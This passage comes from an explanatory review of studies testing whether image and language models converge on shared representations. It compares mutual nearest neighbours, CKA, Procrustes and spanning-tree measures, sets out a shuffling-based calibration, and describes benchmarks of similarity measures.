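The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both models. If the models are unrelated, the expected score is k/(n − 1), which is the chance that an input's neighbour in one model is also its neighbour in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01.

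In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks shared more neighbours with each other. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks trained on many different collections of real and synthetic images, so differences in training data may explain some of the disagreement among the weaker models.

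Huh and colleagues' second experiment compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models. But the scores only reached 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours were the same. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

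They had first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA) and found only a very weak trend. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it also compares exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as they used fewer neighbours.

Their theoretical argument predicts more than shared neighbours. Some forms of contrastive training make the dot product of two inputs' vectors equal, up to a constant, to

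log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If pictures and texts were both one-to-one recordings of the same events, these probabilities would be the same for both. The two models' dot products would then differ only by a constant, which centring removes, so linear CKA would be 1. Real pictures and captions don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech.

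### Why larger models can score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues identified two effects that raise similarity scores as models grow, even if the models are unrelated.

Width can raise CKA by chance. When vectors of independent noise have many more coordinates than there are inputs, they have nearly the same length and are nearly at right angles. The matrix of dot products is then almost the same in every model, so CKA is high. In the experiment with pictures and captions, the number of coordinates ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. For noise, a ratio of 8 in both models gives a linear CKA of about 0.89. Real hidden vectors vary mainly in fewer directions, so their chance score is lower.

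Width also inflates the scores of related models. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which the true linear CKA can be 0.25, but the measured value approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this problem because its chance score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width.

The other effect is that deeper models tend to have a higher maximum score, because there are more pairs of layers to compare. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

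To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compare the score with scores for shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and find the maximum again. Repeat this several hundred times.
3. Find the threshold τ that about 5 per cent of all these maxima exceed.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

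For example, if T = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. A perfect score remains 1. Shuffling destroys the pairing of inputs but leaves each model's geometry intact, so the shuffled scores include the effect of width. They also include the effect of depth if the search over layers is repeated after each shuffle. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the depth effect in the calibrated score.

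### Shared neighbours survive the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on pictures and captions with 12 language models and 17 image models, which form 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the image models. The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs with DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels.

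| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the global measures therefore weakens considerably, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changes. The third row suggests that depth matters as well as width. The version of CKA in that row already corrects for width, so the search over layers probably explains most of its remaining trend.

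All 204 model pairs still had more global similarity than chance would explain, but there is little evidence that this similarity increases as models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on shared neighbourhoods.

They also tested whether models agree on how far apart neighbours are, using CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (σ = 0.1), which responds only to the closest inputs. After calibration the scores were about zero, and they concluded that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

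This test may be too insensitive to support that conclusion. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between each input and its nearest neighbour on the same kind of data, and found an average of 0.80 in a DINOv2 model and 0.50 in the language model OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 0.63, where the kernel's value is exp(−0.4/0.02), or about two billionths. Under this kernel, almost every input is therefore similar only to itself, which leaves hardly any distances to compare.

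### Separating scale from distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the earlier comparison changed two properties of the measure at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA and Procrustes are global and depend on numerical values, so either property could explain the difference in results.

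They therefore built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all inputs. To build it, we go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and link each pair that isn't already connected, directly or through other inputs. The tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models have in common.

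In the earlier four-object example, the trees are:

- model A: dog–cat, car–truck and cat–car
- model B: car–truck, dog–cat and dog–car
- model C: cat–car, dog–truck and dog–car

A and B share two of three links, so their overlap is 0.67. A and C share only the cat–car link, so their overlap is 0.33. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

You and colleagues applied both measures to 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 pictures and captions, using the shuffling calibration. All pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures, and the scores generally rose with model size. The rank correlation between the local and global scores across pairs was 0.968. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to the structure of the whole set.

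The tree is weaker evidence of global agreement than this suggests. If all distances differ, the tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At most two inputs can share such a link, so these links make up at least half of the tree. These local links may explain part of the high correlation.

The tree also carries little information about how distant clusters are arranged. If 1,024 inputs form ten tight clusters, only nine of the 1,023 links run between clusters. Two models could arrange the clusters quite differently and still have an overlap above 0.99. You et al. acknowledge that single links need not be long and that the tree doesn't capture the full global geometry.

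### What happens when distances must agree?

You and colleagues then kept the shared neighbours and shared tree links fixed, but counted each one less if its length differed between the models. They first divided all distances in each model by their 90th percentile. A link with lengths D and D′ then receives the weight

exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ)

Here τ sets how strictly the lengths must agree, and is unrelated to the threshold in the calibration. If one length is 10 per cent greater than the other, the link counts as 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

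The table shows the percentage of the original calibrated score that remained. In each cell, the first number is for shared neighbours and the second is for the tree.

| τ | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Approximate Riemannian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6 / 83.0 | 84.4 / 84.9 | 79.0 / 72.4 |
| 0.1 | 39.2 / 34.9 | 35.5 / 35.2 | 25.8 / 20.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 4.7 / 5.6 | 3.2 / 3.0 |

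The local and global scores fell almost equally, so requiring distances to agree matters much more here than the change of scale. The cosine version uses the difference between two cosines instead of the difference between log distances, and gives similar results.

The Riemannian version tests whether the low agreement comes from using straight-line distance. For each input, You and colleagues used its 30 nearest neighbours to estimate how widely the data spread in ten main directions. They measured short steps relative to this spread and, for the tree links, added up the steps along the shortest path through neighbouring inputs. Agreement was even lower than with Euclidean distance. This doesn't rule out agreement under another geodesic distance, because the method is only one approximation.

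Two models can agree fairly closely and still score as low as 5.8 or 5.5 per cent at τ = 0.01, because a high score there requires nearly identical distances. A mismatch of only 1 per cent reduces a link's weight to 0.37. The 85.6 per cent that remained at τ = 1 is what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by very roughly a sixth.

To test whether larger models agree more closely on distances, You et al. computed the rank correlation between model size and score within each model family. A uniform fall in all scores would leave this correlation unchanged. The table gives the averages.

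| | Links only | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model size, neighbours | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model size, tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Image model size, neighbours | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Image model size, tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The trend weakens in all four rows, but much less for image models than for language models. Larger image models still tended to agree better with language models when distances had to match within a few per cent. Distances therefore seem to converge, but more weakly than neighbours do. The overall pattern was the same in 143 pairs of video and language models.

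Gröger et al. and You et al. both find that more capable models share more neighbours, that width and depth don't explain this, and that agreement on distances is much weaker. Gröger et al. limit the shared structure to neighbourhoods, while You et al. also find it in the links that span the whole set of inputs. Neither result shows that models increasingly place distant groups of inputs in the same arrangement.

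### How local are ten neighbours?

Koepke and colleagues question whether the shared neighbourhoods are local. Among 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and some may have little to do with the input because nothing closer is available. A picture of a car might have other vehicles as neighbours in both models because the collection contains few cars.

One test of this added more inputs to the set from which neighbours are drawn. For a DINOv2 model and OpenLLaMA, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 on 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When the set includes more cars, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

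The chance score also falls as the collection grows, so 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But two matching representations would share neighbours at every level of detail. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so adding data doesn't automatically lower the score. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the nearest 1 per cent of inputs as neighbours, the score for pictures and captions stayed stable.

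The trend with capability also depended on the level of detail. With a million pairs, stronger language models no longer shared more of their ten nearest neighbours with the image model, but they did share more of their nearest 1 per cent. What Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may therefore be agreement on broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models, using 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. Of the 55 models they evaluated, they looked at those that beat the strongest model in the original study on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average alignment did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. They kept the image models fixed, so they didn't test what happens when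 both kinds of model improve.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap between images and text. Longer captions raised agreement on ImageNet pictures, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. With rich captions, CKA between image and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value between image models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses the order of all distances, reached only 51 to 58 per cent of its own value between image models.

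Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure. Their within-class results fit that interpretation less well. When they compared only pictures of the same class, RSA reached 77 to 85 per cent of its value between image models, which is closer than for the full set. The falling neighbour scores therefore support their interpretation better than the RSA results do.

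### Which measures track differences that matter?

A trend in similarity is more useful if the measure also reflects how models behave. Huh and colleagues found that language models more closely aligned with DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But model size could explain both the alignment and the test results, so this finding doesn't show that the alignment score contains information beyond a model's general capability.

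Benchmarks address the problem by constructing cases where the right answer is at least partly known. An early one, from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (2021), required a measure to respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore changes that don't. Procrustes distance, a classical baseline, did surprisingly well compared with CKA and measures based on canonical correlations, but in some settings all the measures failed.

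Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, built a much larger benchmark with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests:

| Test | What is compared | What a good measure should find |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ten training runs that differ only in their random seed | less similarity when accuracies differ more |
| Outputs | the same ten runs | less similarity when predictions differ more |
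| Random labels | groups trained with different shares of random labels | more similarity within groups than between them |
| Shortcuts | groups trained with an added clue that reveals the label more or less reliably | more similarity within groups than between them |
| Augmentation | groups trained with different amounts of altered data | more similarity within groups than between them |
| Layers | layers of one network | less similarity between layers that are farther apart |

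The shortcut test checks for the kind of failure that Dujmović and colleagues found in RSA, which rated a network that relied on a single pixel as similar to an ordinary one. The clues in the test images are random, so a network that relies on them can no longer use them to find the right class.

The other tests depend on assumptions that may not hold. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models with matching representations can give different predictions because their final classifiers differ. The random-label test assumes that networks trained on random labels resemble each other. But Morcos and colleagues found, using canonical-correlation analysis, that memorising networks were about as different from each other as from networks that generalise. If that is correct, an accurate measure could fail this test.

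The rankings also vary with the type of model. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, the best measure for vision models was not the best for language models.

Bo, Soni and colleagues compared eight similarity measures with the behaviour of vision models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024). Linear regression, which is common in neuroscience, matched behaviour only moderately well. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which are both global measures, were among the best at matching differences in behaviour and at separating trained from untrained networks. They can therefore still be useful for comparing how vision models behave, even though their trend with language-model capability weakened considerably after calibration.
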